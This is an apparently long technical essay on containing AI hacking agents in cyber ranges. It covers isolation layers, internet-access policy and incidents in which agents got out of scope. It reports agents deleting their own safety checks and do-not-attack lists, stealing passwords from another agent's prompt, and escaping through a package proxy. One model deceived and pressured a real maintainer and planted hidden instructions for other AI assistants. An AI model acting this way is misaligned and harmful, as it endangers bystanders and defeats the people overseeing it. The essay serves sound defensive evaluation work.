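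This is much better than trusting the logs, but the checks took place after the run, so the timing of each takeover still depends on the logs. Both checks also looked for evidence on machines that the worm controlled, where an agent trying to mislead the researchers could have planted or removed it. Recording network traffic from the hypervisor would add evidence that the agent can't edit.

Whether an agent correctly identified a flaw depends on what the agent wrote, so a probe cannot establish it. Instead, the team gave another language model the agent's list of suspected flaws and the correct answer, and asked it to judge whether they matched. A list can contain several guesses, and in 18 attempts it included the correct flaw but the agent pursued a wrong one. The identification figures are therefore less reliable than the figures for takeovers and copies.

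In AgentCyberRange, the agent must leave a marker file on each machine it captures. If the task requires administrator rights, the file has to go in a folder that only an administrator can write to. A checker looks for the files at regular intervals, so it can also record progress over time. This method is simple and takes few resources, but an agent that captures a machine and doesn't leave the file gets no credit. An agent might also get credit for more control than it has if it exploits a flaw that only lets it write files.

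The web applications need a different check, because one application may contain several flaws of the same type. The checker first confirms that the attack had a real effect, such as revealing a random value hidden in the database. It then checks that the agent attacked the intended part of the application.

### What happened in Toronto

On average, the worm identified flaws on 31.3 of the 33 machines, took over 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. In the diagrams of individual runs, the worm took over between 12 and 27 machines.

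Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. Their figure matches 23.1 of 31.3, which counts only the machines where the worm had identified the flaw. Excluding one machine from the ten runs in which it was impossible to exploit raises the 70% to about 71%. Their figure for copying, 61.8% of the network, is correct.

The paper also gives an exploitation success rate of 44% over all attempts, but the worm took over the machine in 346 of its 954 attempts, which is 36%. The 44% figure is correct only for the 785 attempts in which the worm identified the flaw. The averages per run are consistent with these totals, since 346 takeovers over 15 runs is 23.1 per run. A separate list of results for each machine adds up to 996 attempts and 337 takeovers, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

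The worm took over 70% of the machines even though only 36% of its attempts succeeded, because its copies kept retrying the difficult ones. All 15 attempts on one machine succeeded, while the two hardest machines were taken over only once each in a combined 103 attempts. In a longer run, the worm has already taken over the easy machines and most new attempts are against hard ones, so the success rate per attempt may fall even as the worm takes over more of the network. The number of machines taken over within a fixed time is therefore a better main measure.

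When the worm identified a flaw but failed to exploit it, its approach was usually right. About two-thirds of these failures came from faulty attack code or misused tools. A model of the same size that writes better code would probably do better on the same network, so these results are likely to become outdated quickly.

### How the other ranges compare

The Last Ones was once a hard test but is now an easier one, and AISI describes it as a small, weakly defended network. No publicly released model had finished it before April 2026, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on it that month and has since built a series of harder ranges. Liu and colleagues point out that AISI designed The Last Ones as a measurement study and hasn't opened it to other researchers. Keeping it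 private makes it harder for models to learn the answers in training, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

In AgentCyberRange's results, published in June 2026, the best of six systems was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the company's Codex harness. Given only the addresses of the entry points, it completed 31.7% of the tasks in the eight ranges, averaged over three attempts. Given a map of the network and details of the flaws, it completed 46.3%. On the web applications, it found 16.1% of the flaws without help and 33.0% when told their locations and types. Claude Opus 4.7 came second in the ranges without hints, at 15.0%, a score that excludes 12 trials in which it refused to continue.

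The Toronto worm was tested under easier conditions than GPT-5.5, so its 70% doesn't mean that its small model was the better attacker. The worm had a week, many copies working at once, and a network where nearly every machine was vulnerable, while GPT-5.5 had two hours and 500 steps on networks full of decoys. Scores depend on the network, so a team that wants to compare models has to run them on the same one, with the same time and tools.

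Results for the Zero Energy range came out in December 2026. The goal was to obtain a reusable credential for the main administrator account in the research domain. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The range took far longer to build than to solve, and a team planning an expensive range should expect the same.

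AISI wanted the models to break into the outward-facing machines first, but an error in the range's router configuration let them reach protected internal services from the start, though without login details. The runs therefore measured what the models could do from inside the network and provide little evidence about whether they could have got in. AISI plans to correct the error and test the two starting positions separately, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

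## Isolating the machines

The miniature testbed has a rule that blocks all traffic to the Internet. The researchers could set this rule on the agent's own machine or on the host that runs it. The commands might look almost identical, but only a rule on the host contains the agent.

### Controls the agent can't reach

An agent that is good at hacking often gains administrator rights on the machine it works from, and some testbeds give it those rights at the start. With them, the agent can turn off a firewall, end a monitoring program or delete a stop switch. Guan and colleagues therefore built the Toronto testbed on the rule that whatever enforces the containment must run where the agent has no control. They ran the enforcement in the operating system of the host that ran the virtual machines.

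Malware researchers had reached a similar view earlier. In 2012, Rossow and colleagues advised analysts to run their monitoring with higher privileges than the malware's, because malware that gets into the kernel can tamper with anything else there. GQ, the malware farm that Kreibich and colleagues described in 2011, sent all traffic from its infected machines through a gateway. A separate server determined whether each connection was allowed, slowed, dropped or redirected to a stand-in. For a new specimen, the operators first blocked everything, then allowed only the traffic they understood.

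An agent may remove controls that it can reach, as the Toronto worm did. In addition to the controls on the host, the researchers had put a few in the worm's own code, and the worm removed them when they blocked it. One was a list of addresses it must not attack, such as machines the researchers might use for debugging or monitoring. At various points, the worm found the list and deleted the address it was about to attack. The controls on the host kept working, and nothing escaped.

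Another control made each new copy check that it was running in a virtual machine. A bug made the check fail on two of the operating systems, so copies there shut down as soon as they started. Several times, the worm read the error message, removed the check and tried again successfully. Nobody had told it to remove the check, which it handled like any other bug that stopped a copy from running.

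A stop switch inside the machine has the same weakness. In two runs, the worm set up a captured machine so that a copy would come back after somebody killed it. To be sure of stopping an agent, researchers should pause or delete its virtual machine from the host.

Guan and colleagues properly protected one part of the worm's code. They used the hypervisor to make the first copy's files read-only, so the copy couldn't edit them even with administrator rights.

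### Why a written limit isn't a boundary

An instruction in an agent's prompt is weaker than a control in its code, because the agent can ignore the instruction without editing anything. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, encountered this problem while testing AI attackers on networks with and without AI defenders. When an attacker couldn't get into its intended targets, it targeted the range's own infrastructure: the platform that hosted the virtual machines, the management network and the defender's machine.

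In response, the team added sentences to the prompt that put these systems out of scope. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compare this to the rules of engagement that tell human penetration testers, who are hired to break into systems, what they may attack. The comparison is only partly right, because human testers follow the rules in large part to avoid losing their jobs or being prosecuted, and an agent faces neither risk.

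They noticed the behaviour during development and don't report how often it happened or how reliably the added sentences prevented it. In the same experiments, the attacker didn't follow the prompt's instruction to work slowly and quietly. It scanned networks and guessed passwords so noisily that the defenders detected it easily.

In one experiment, the attacking and defending agents shared a management machine. The attacker read the defender's prompt, which contained administrator passwords for every machine the defender protected, and used the passwords to bypass the defences. The team then moved the two agents to separate machines with separate file systems, so the attacker could no longer open the prompt file.

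The same approach would protect the range's infrastructure. If the agent's machine has no route to the management network, it doesn't matter much whether the agent follows the prompt. A written limit is still worth including because it prevents some honest mistakes and makes it clear afterwards that an action was out of scope.

### Containers, virtual machines and disconnected hardware

Types of isolation differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's requests. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for AI coding agents, distinguishes systems that share the host's kernel from those that give each workload its own. It also covers isolation inside a programming language, as when a browser runs code from a web page, but this doesn't work for an agent that needs a whole operating system.

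| Type | What separates the agent from the host | Main cost | What it can't easily run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Restrictions in the kernel they share | Weak protection if the kernel has a flaw | Windows on a Linux host, or targets that need their own kernel |
| Container with a substitute kernel | A program that handles requests in place of the host's kernel | Some software behaves differently | Windows, and usually GPU work |
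| Minimal virtual machine | Its own kernel and a hypervisor with few simulated devices | Fixed memory and processor limits | Windows, and usually GPU work |
| Full virtual machine | Its own kernel and a hypervisor with many simulated devices | More memory, and more hypervisor code to attack | Very little |
| Disconnected hardware | Nothing within the machine, but no network path to the outside | Dedicated equipment and people on site | Models that run only on a vendor's servers |

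Containers are the most common choice for running an agent's code, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The harness starts a fresh one for each attempt and destroys it afterwards. Containers on the same machine share its kernel, so code that takes over the kernel controls everything else running on it. AISI reported in 2026 that advanced models, when told to try, could reliably break out of containers that had common configuration mistakes.

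AISI's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for its evaluation software, warns against relying on an ordinary user account to contain a hostile model, because the model may be able to gain administrator rights inside the container.

Containers also limit what researchers can use as targets. Three of the Toronto machines had seeded flaws in the kernel. To reproduce those flaws in containers, the team would have had to run a flawed kernel on the host, and an agent that exploited it could have taken over the host.

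An intermediate option is a substitute kernel, an ordinary program that imitates a kernel, so an attack written for the host's kernel hits the imitation instead. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses one called gVisor in its evaluation platform. METR's *Isolation Levels* points out that gVisor can look less secure than a plain container, because some dangerous features seem to be available from inside but are also imitations. METR therefore advises anyone scoring a breakout test to check whether the agent reached the host.

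A minimal virtual machine has a real kernel of its own and very little else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes a commercial service that starts one in under 200 milliseconds.

Isolation can limit which programs run and how quickly they start. Some of METR's minimal virtual machines can't run older 32-bit programs or browsers that build their own sandbox. On one type, METR measured how fast a simple loop could start programs on half a processor. The loop started about 35 a second with the strictest network settings, compared with about 410 on an open network, because the strict settings made each start wait until the system had recorded it. The difference disappeared when 64 loops ran at once.

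*Sandbox Network Isolation* describes how METR applies the containment rule directly in the strictest network setting. The virtual machine has no network card. A relay carries its connections to a proxy outside the machine, and code inside can't loosen the proxy's rules.

Full virtual machines can run almost anything, including Windows. Guan and colleagues could not use minimal virtual machines because they had Windows targets. Their 15 simultaneous runs required 495 full virtual machines, each with its own operating system.

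GPUs complicate every type of isolation. None of METR's hardened options can give an agent a GPU, so an agent that needs one runs in an ordinary container. METR recommends compensating by blocking Internet access, monitoring more closely and requiring human approval, or using dedicated equipment instead.

Physically disconnected hardware gives the strongest protection against escape over a network, because a configuration mistake can't connect machines that have no physical link to the outside. DARPA ran its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated hacking systems, on a purpose-built network with no outside connection. GQ could also run malware on physical computers, partly because some malware behaves differently in a virtual machine. Those computers still reached the outside through the gateway.

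A disconnected laboratory needs all its software in advance. AISI's evaluation software can run from images already stored on the machine, if the team has also downloaded its supporting tools. The model also has to run inside the laboratory, which rules out most commercial models unless the vendor runs the test. The small Toronto model would have been suitable. People still have to carry results out, and the agent can attack every machine it can reach inside the laboratory.

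Researchers can combine several types of isolation. TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, had to run code from outside teams on machines at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the programme ran the code in containers inside virtual machines and blocked access to the local network and the Internet. Code that escaped its container would still have been inside a virtual machine.

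### How the Inspect toolkit grades isolation

AISI released the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025 to help evaluators choose among these options. The accompanying protocol has separate grades for tool, host and network isolation, the three axes seen in the miniature testbed.

Treating the axes separately is useful because a test can be strict on one and loose on another. The Toronto testbed was loose on tooling by design. The worm had a full command line and attack tools, so nearly all the protection had to come from host and network isolation. A model that can only answer questions needs much less of both because it can't act on the machine.

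The toolkit has three plugins. One runs small groups of containers. Another manages larger sets and starts or stops containers as demand changes. The third runs virtual machines, and UK AISI recommends it for high-risk evaluations. AISI expects the senior person responsible for an evaluation and its technical lead to choose between the plugins case by case.

A team that picks the right plugin can still undo the plugin's protection with a configuration file. By default, Inspect creates a container with no network access. If the team provides its own configuration, perhaps only to set a memory limit, that file replaces the whole default, including the network block. The container can then reach the Internet unless somebody adds the block back. AISI explains this in the documentation, but a researcher could easily miss it.

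The network block also applies only to programs inside the container. The harness runs outside, so a web search tool that it runs directly can still reach the Internet. Inspect checks that the container software is recent enough to have the features Inspect needs, but it doesn't check for security updates.

METR handles missing protections more safely. At its strict level, an evaluation that can't run with all the required controls stops with an error, and one set to use the Internet without permission doesn't start. This is annoying when a task is harmless, but a forgotten setting usually delays the team by an hour instead of breaking containment.

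### The four layers at Toronto

Guan and colleagues put four layers of control around their virtual machines.

The first layer is a default-deny firewall on the host. It allows traffic between machines in the same test network, web requests, and replies on connections that are already open. It drops all other outbound traffic. The machines can also contact five services on the host, which look up domain names, set the clock, record events, pass questions to the language model and issue launch permits.

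The worm can make web requests, but the host diverts them to a second layer of isolation, a proxy on a separate server. Before the run, the team loaded the proxy with copies of software packages that the worm might need to install itself. The proxy serves those copies and returns an ordinary error for anything else, so the network seems to have a limited Internet connection. The worm has no proxy settings to find or change.

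On one target, the team had forgotten to install the certificate that made the proxy look like a genuine website. Downloads failed there until the worm found another way to request the same packages. The proxy intercepted those requests too, because the diversion doesn't depend on how the worm behaves.

The third layer restricts the servers themselves. A proxy may contact a website to refresh its cached copies, and a name service may forward a query to another name service, so the worm could use either to send something out. Before releasing the worm, the team put the proxy into offline mode and blocked all outbound traffic from the three servers, apart from listed exceptions.

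The fourth layer is the launch permit, which each copy of the worm must get from a service on the host before it starts. If the service refuses, the copy shuts down. This is meant to prevent accidents such as a researcher starting the worm on a laptop. Two of the three checks run in the worm's own code, including the virtual-machine check that the worm removed. The third runs on the host, which rejects requests from addresses outside the test network.

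The firewall, the proxy and the outbound block are security boundaries, because the worm would have to break out of its virtual machine to change them. The launch permit only catches mistakes, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who stole the source code could delete the permit.

### One package download

Suppose the worm has captured a Linux machine and needs a software library to install a copy of itself there. The machine first looks up the address of the package website. The name service on the host receives the lookup, but the outbound block prevents it from querying an outside server.

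The machine then sends an encrypted web request. The firewall lets it through, and the host diverts it to the proxy. Normally, the proxy would contact the real website to read its certificate before imitating it. Here, a small program on the proxy server answers in the website's place. The proxy then sends the worm a stored copy of the library, so no traffic leaves the laboratory.

If only the small program that stands in for the website were removed, the proxy would try to contact the real site. The outbound block would stop any traffic from leaving, so the download would fail.

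Without the outbound block, the stand-in would still answer and the offline proxy would still not refresh its copies, so the download itself would stay inside the testbed. The name service is a weaker point because it could then forward the worm's query to an outside server, and the query might carry a little information out.

Removing the firewall's default-deny rule wouldn't change this download, because the host would still divert web requests to the proxy. It would matter a great deal for other kinds of traffic, because the team relied on the firewall alone to control them. The outbound block wouldn't replace the rule, because it applies to traffic the servers create themselves, not to traffic that passes through them from a virtual machine.

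The most serious single failure is losing the diversion, for example if an operator accidentally deletes it. The firewall would still allow the web request, which would then follow the host's normal route towards the Internet. Guan and colleagues identify this path and point out that the worm can't open it from inside a virtual machine. A watchdog program checks the diversion every 60 seconds and restores it if it is missing.

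The watchdog limits how long the failure lasts but doesn't prevent it. For up to a minute, downloads could reach the real website unless equipment further out blocked them, because the paper describes nothing on the host that would clearly stop them. An agent can send many requests in that time. The firewall could prevent this by allowing web traffic only on the connection that leads to the proxy, so that downloads would fail if the diversion were lost.

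A separate health checker monitors all the containment rules. If one is missing, the launch service refuses new permits until the rule is restored. But copies that are already running keep running, and the worm had proved able to edit its launch checks. The health checker is therefore best at catching errors before a run begins.

Removing the launch permit wouldn't affect the download at all.

### The risks that remain

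Guan and colleagues describe the four layers as independent, which is fair for most accidents but not for a successful attack on the hypervisor. An agent that took control of the host could change its firewall, remove the diversion and lift the host's own outbound block. A block on separate equipment, such as a router that the host can't reconfigure, would still work. The team could also have unplugged the outside connection during the runs, since the experiment needed nothing from the Internet once they had stored the packages.

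The team accept that their hypervisor is easier to attack than the minimal ones that cloud companies use. The team reduced the number of simulated devices where they could, but the Windows machines needed older types of simulated network card and disk. In their list of remaining risks, they overlook this exception and describe all the machines as having only the simpler devices.

Guan and colleagues argue that an escape would require a previously unknown flaw in well-maintained software, and that their worm had shown no skill at attacking hypervisors. That argument is reasonable for a small model in early 2026, but it won't hold for every later model. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a paper on cheating in coding tests, notes that agents have already escaped containers and found new bugs in virtual machines. It still assumes that isolation works, on the grounds that developers will repair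 such bugs. If that assumption is wrong, a coding test might produce a false score, but a worm experiment could put other people's computers at risk.

The Toronto team concedes that direct GPU access is another risk. It lets a virtual machine use a physical GPU that can read and write the computer's memory. Special hardware limits which parts of memory the GPU can reach, and the team kept each GPU in a separate group, but cloud providers avoid giving direct access to customers they don't trust. The team used direct access only in the separate test with real GPUs, because the week-long runs used the shared pool outside the virtual machines.

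The shared pool adds a smaller risk, because the relay to the model is one of the five services the worm can contact on the host. The relay provides no command line or files and returns only text from the model, but an agent could still attack the relay software. The other four services need the same scrutiny.

After the experiments, a review found a small gap in the rule that protected the host's services. The host enforced the rule outside the agent's control, as it should, but the rule identified test machines by the source address on their traffic, which a machine can fake, instead of by the connection the traffic arrived on. A captured machine could have sent one-way messages to a few services, but it couldn't have opened an ordinary connection to them. Guan and colleagues rate the gap as low in severity and recommend that future testbeds identify machines by the connection their traffic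 arrives on.

An agent can also learn about a sandbox's owners from inside it. AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox that could reach only language models, through internal proxies, and told it to learn what it could about its surroundings. It found AISI's name in network settings and security certificates, worked out the operator's full name, mapped part of AISI's cloud systems and pieced together a timeline of its research. The agent did this without escaping, but the information would help an agent planning an escape. Before the first run, somebody should remove real names from the certificates, settings and files that the agent can read, which takes little effort.

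## Deciding whether the agents may use the internet

The miniature testbed blocks all outbound traffic, which is the easiest rule to enforce but not always a practical one. An agent may need software that nobody thought to install, and the model driving the agent often runs on a vendor's servers. Some researchers also want the agent to have everything a human attacker would have, including the web. Each extra connection lets researchers measure more but also puts more people within the agent's reach.

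### No connection, or stored copies

An agent without internet access can use only what the researchers gave it and what the model learned in training. This suits comparisons between models, because nothing outside the testbed can change between runs. It also keeps the agent from looking up the answer. But an attack can fail for lack of a library that a human would have downloaded in a minute, so the score partly measures how well the researchers guessed what the agent would need.

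Storing copies of software packages inside the testbed, as the Toronto team did behind its proxy, removes most of this problem. The agent can then install ordinary tools without sending traffic outside the laboratory. But the copies go out of date, and the test still won't show whether the agent could find an unusual tool on the web.

A package server that can still fetch new packages is part of the boundary. In the summer of 2026, agents in an isolated evaluation at OpenAI escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recounts the case. The Toronto team guarded against this kind of escape by taking its proxy offline before the runs.

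### One route, to the model provider

A commercial model needs a connection to its provider. In the miniature, the harness has that connection and runs outside the sandbox, so the agent's own machine needs no outside connection. Some attack programs bundle the harness with the hacking tools, so the whole bundle needs a connection to the model.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had to contain a program like this when they tested a trap for AI attackers in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. A router monitors visitors to a web application and, once it identifies an attacker, sends all of that attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. One of the attackers in the study was ARTEX, an open-source attack framework released in July 2026. Criminals and spies were using it by late August, and its author has since withdrawn it. In the study, ARTEX used a DeepSeek model that ran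 on DeepSeek's servers.

The team put ARTEX on internal networks whose only way out was a proxy that allowed connections only to DeepSeek's model service. A small monitoring program next to the agent sent all other outbound traffic to a dead end and logged each attempt. The team also switched off ARTEX's tools for searching the web and fetching pages.

Before each part of the experiment, Roh and colleagues checked that the model service was reachable only through the proxy, that the target was reachable, that outside addresses were unreachable, and that blocked attempts appeared in the log. Without the last check, an empty log could mean either that the agent never tried to get out or that the logging was broken. The runs with the trap needed an extra component to join ARTEX's network to the router, so the team repeated the checks with that component in place.

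ARTEX was still a capable attacker without web access. It broke into 20 of 40 undefended applications in one set and 15 of 20 in another, without being told which flaws they contained. With the trap in place, it broke into none of the real applications, and many of its attacks worked only on the copy.

The experiment can't show how much better ARTEX would have done with web access. But web access would have changed what the experiment measured, because an agent that recognises an application can look up its published flaws. Roh and colleagues treated attempts to do this as cheating. They threw out one run because the agent had tried to fetch an outside page, even though the network had blocked the request. The concern extends beyond this experiment, as AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

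The closed network also narrowed the choice of targets. When the team built its own set of 20 vulnerable applications, it left out flaws that an attacker can exploit only if the target connects back to the attacker.

A single route to the model provider also has less obvious risks. Everything the agent reads and writes passes through the provider, including any working exploit. Some providers also offer a web search that runs on their own servers, which would let the agent read the web without a new connection from the testbed. The team has to turn such features off in its requests to the provider, because a firewall won't detect them.

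A network check also won't find channels inside the testbed. All the ARTEX runs shared one installation with a permanent database, and in 147 of 176 runs the database returned records from other tasks. In 22 runs, some of those records came from an earlier attack on the same flaw. Roh and colleagues don't know whether the records helped or misled the attacker, but the trap still made a clear difference when they excluded the tasks with same-flaw records. A fresh installation for each run would have prevented the problem.

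### An approved list of sites

An approved list limits the agent to certain named sites. Researchers can then test whether it finds, installs and learns to use current tools, which stored copies can't fully show. But the list also exposes everyone who uses those sites to the agent, and the most useful sites for a hacking agent include code-sharing platforms and package registries, where anyone with an account can publish.

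During one test, an Anthropic model published a malicious package on a public registry. Anthropic says a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet. According to SC Media, real machines later downloaded and ran the package. The same thing could have happened if the model had been limited to a list of approved sites that included the registry.

A list of site names is too coarse, so the rule should also cover what the agent may do on each site, for example by allowing downloads but blocking uploads, logins and new accounts. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the equipment that enforces such a rule has to decrypt it first. This takes much more work than checking site names, and a little information can still get out through download requests.

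### Open access at AISI

An agent with open access can use the internet as a human attacker would, and everyone on the internet is exposed to the agent. UK AISI allowed open access in its cyber ranges to measure the most a model could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what happened between 25 and 28 July 2026.

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare an existing range with a new one. The agents ran on virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI connected these machines to the internet so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters.

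In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test, some of them aimed at real people. In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Agents also tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants and to persuade people to run harmful code. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

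AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when an alert flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no dedicated system for watching the runs as they happened.

No agent broke out of its sandbox, as AISI stresses. None needed to, because no technical barrier stood between the agents and the public.

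The overall rate was 10 in 122 runs, but it varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models stayed in scope in all their runs.

These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The web served as shared memory between runs, rather like ARTEX's database. AISI also traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and says it doesn't yet know how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

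### Why it happened

In August, AISI's main explanation was that the agents were persistently pursuing the task it had set them. The task was hard, and in a number of runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and went out of scope anyway.

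In the main case, the agent also wrongly believed that infecting a real developer's projects would give it control of a machine in the range, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). On a closed network, it would have had no real developer to mistake for a target.

The law firm Pinsent Masons points out in its account of AISI's technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they mustn't do on the internet. AISI hadn't seen a clear need for such instructions because developers had trained the models to behave well. It also admits that it had accepted the risk of open access for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. Other teams could easily repeat this mistake, since they have little reason to review a setting that hasn't caused trouble.

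In August, AISI couldn't say whether the agents had understood that their targets were real. It recreated the situation to find out, and published its analysis on 23 October. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The attack rate didn't fall when they repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model would agree that the attack was harmful and then go ahead with it.

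AISI calls this motivated reasoning, because the model's reasoning favoured whatever conclusion let it continue the task. When Mythos 5 misjudged a target, it mistook a real one for a simulated one, never the reverse. A merely confused model would presumably make both mistakes.

In a separate analysis, Anthropic restarted the model from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The replays started partway through a run that had ended in an attack, so the 83% isn't an estimate of how often the model would attack strangers in a fresh test. The difference between the models is more informative, since Anthropic tested them under similar conditions.

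These findings make it less likely that a sentence in the prompt would have prevented the incident. They don't rule it out, because telling a model that somebody is real is different from forbidding it to contact anyone.

### What AISI changed

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming the evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that AISI had made all three and could resume most of its testing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

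The most relevant change is tighter control of Internet access. In August, AISI said it would build into its ranges the detailed network controls it already used in all its other evaluations, and that teams would have to justify Internet access instead of getting it by default.

AISI also promised monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. The remaining change was to reassess how it designs evaluations and their environments, assuming that a capable model may try to act outside its task. This included checking that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route.

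AISI describes these changes as a first phase, and it resumed most but not all of its testing. By August it had begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it might have missed, and it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts when iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) appeared. It also planned an independent review by METR, but the two organisations were still deciding what the review would cover.

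On 31 August, Anthropic said that outside organisations testing its models with reduced cyber safeguards must use isolated systems with no Internet access by default, according to Dey in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. They must also check the isolation before testing and monitor the models throughout. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that testers must establish whether a task is impossible, which would have caught the faulty prompts at AISI. Because the default allows exceptions, someone still has to decide when testing with Internet access is worth the risk.

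### The dispute over live testing

People who favour live testing argue that closed tests may understate what an AI attacker can do. Real attackers can use the web, and real networks contain much that even a good range like Zero Energy lacks. If an evaluation misses a dangerous ability, a developer may release the model with too few safeguards. AISI allowed open access for similar reasons. The July incident also supports this argument, though uncomfortably, because AISI saw models try to deceive strangers only after it had let the models contact them.

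The ARTEMIS study, in which an AI system outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live company network, is good evidence for testing on real networks. The same comparison would be hard to make on a cyber range, where the designers decide which vulnerabilities there are to find. The network's owner had given permission, which deals with the main legal problem.

A network's owner can permit a test but can't consent on behalf of outside companies whose services the network uses, and staff with files on the machines may not know about the test. A live network also changes from week to week, so a team that tests a newer model a year later won't have the same target. ARTEMIS supports the use of real networks, but that doesn't require open internet access, because a team can let an agent into one consenting organisation's network and block almost every other destination.

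The strangers whom AISI's agents approached had not agreed to take part in the research. SC Media reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas spotted the malicious code and warned the maintainer. Two accounts run by an AI agent then argued with him in public. He didn't know an agent was behind them, and he began to doubt his conclusion until he ran the code in a sandbox and confirmed it was malicious. AISI's finding of no real-world harm may be right about damage to computers, but the student and the maintainer still lost time, and an agent deceived them. Research that carries this risk is very unlikely to qualify for a waiver of consent.

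A closed test can understate an agent's ability, and by how much depends on what the agent would have used the Internet for. Researchers can supply stored copies of tools and documentation, and they can simulate other people's systems, though this is harder. On 28 September, AISI reported on a simulation in which models could carry out supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim by tampering with software the victim relies on. Nobody had asked the models to do this, and the targets were outside the scope of their task. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters off, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

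The simulation therefore showed a large difference in out-of-scope behaviour between two models without involving any outsiders. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had gone out of scope in one of 35 runs on the open Internet. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the behaviour clearly still occurred in the simulation.

A model may attack more freely if it recognises a simulation, which would inflate the rate. This may matter less for Mythos 5, because telling it that its target was real didn't reduce its attacks. But that evidence covers only one model and comes from recreated situations, not live ones.

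A harder objection to answer is that a simulation offers only the opportunities its designers thought of. AISI hadn't expected agents to target real people, so before July it probably wouldn't have built any simulated people for them to target. A closed network with good logs can reveal some of the opportunities the designers missed. If an agent tries to open an account on a site it can't reach, the researchers can see the blocked request, add a simulated version of the site and run the test again. For most ranges, this works well enough to make open access hard to justify. It is slower than giving the agent access to the web, but the delay falls on the researchers themselves.

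## Checking that the test network is closed

In the miniature testbed, a single rule on the host blocks all traffic to the Internet. Somebody could delete that rule, apply it to the wrong network or forget to write it, and the researchers might not notice for months, because the agent would still attack the web server and the workstation and its scores would look normal. The mistake would only matter once an agent looked for something outside the range, and that agent could reach the Internet without having to break out.

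Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the Internet from test environments run by Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for security risks before their release, and broke into the systems of real organisations. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that the company corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The earliest known intrusion was in January 2026, but nobody found the open connection until July.

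### The cases at four companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face. Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have had Internet access and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. In four of the six, the model had attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

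In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. All seven were capture-the-flag exercises in environments Irregular had built, and each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | Runs | How it reached the Internet | What it did there | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Through the target machines | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |
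| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Directly from its own container | Downloaded a company's user records and, in at least one run, deleted an account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | With login details it found in the range | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
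| Internal research model | 1 | Through the target machines | Broke into unrelated systems at neighbouring addresses | It recognised a real company and stopped |

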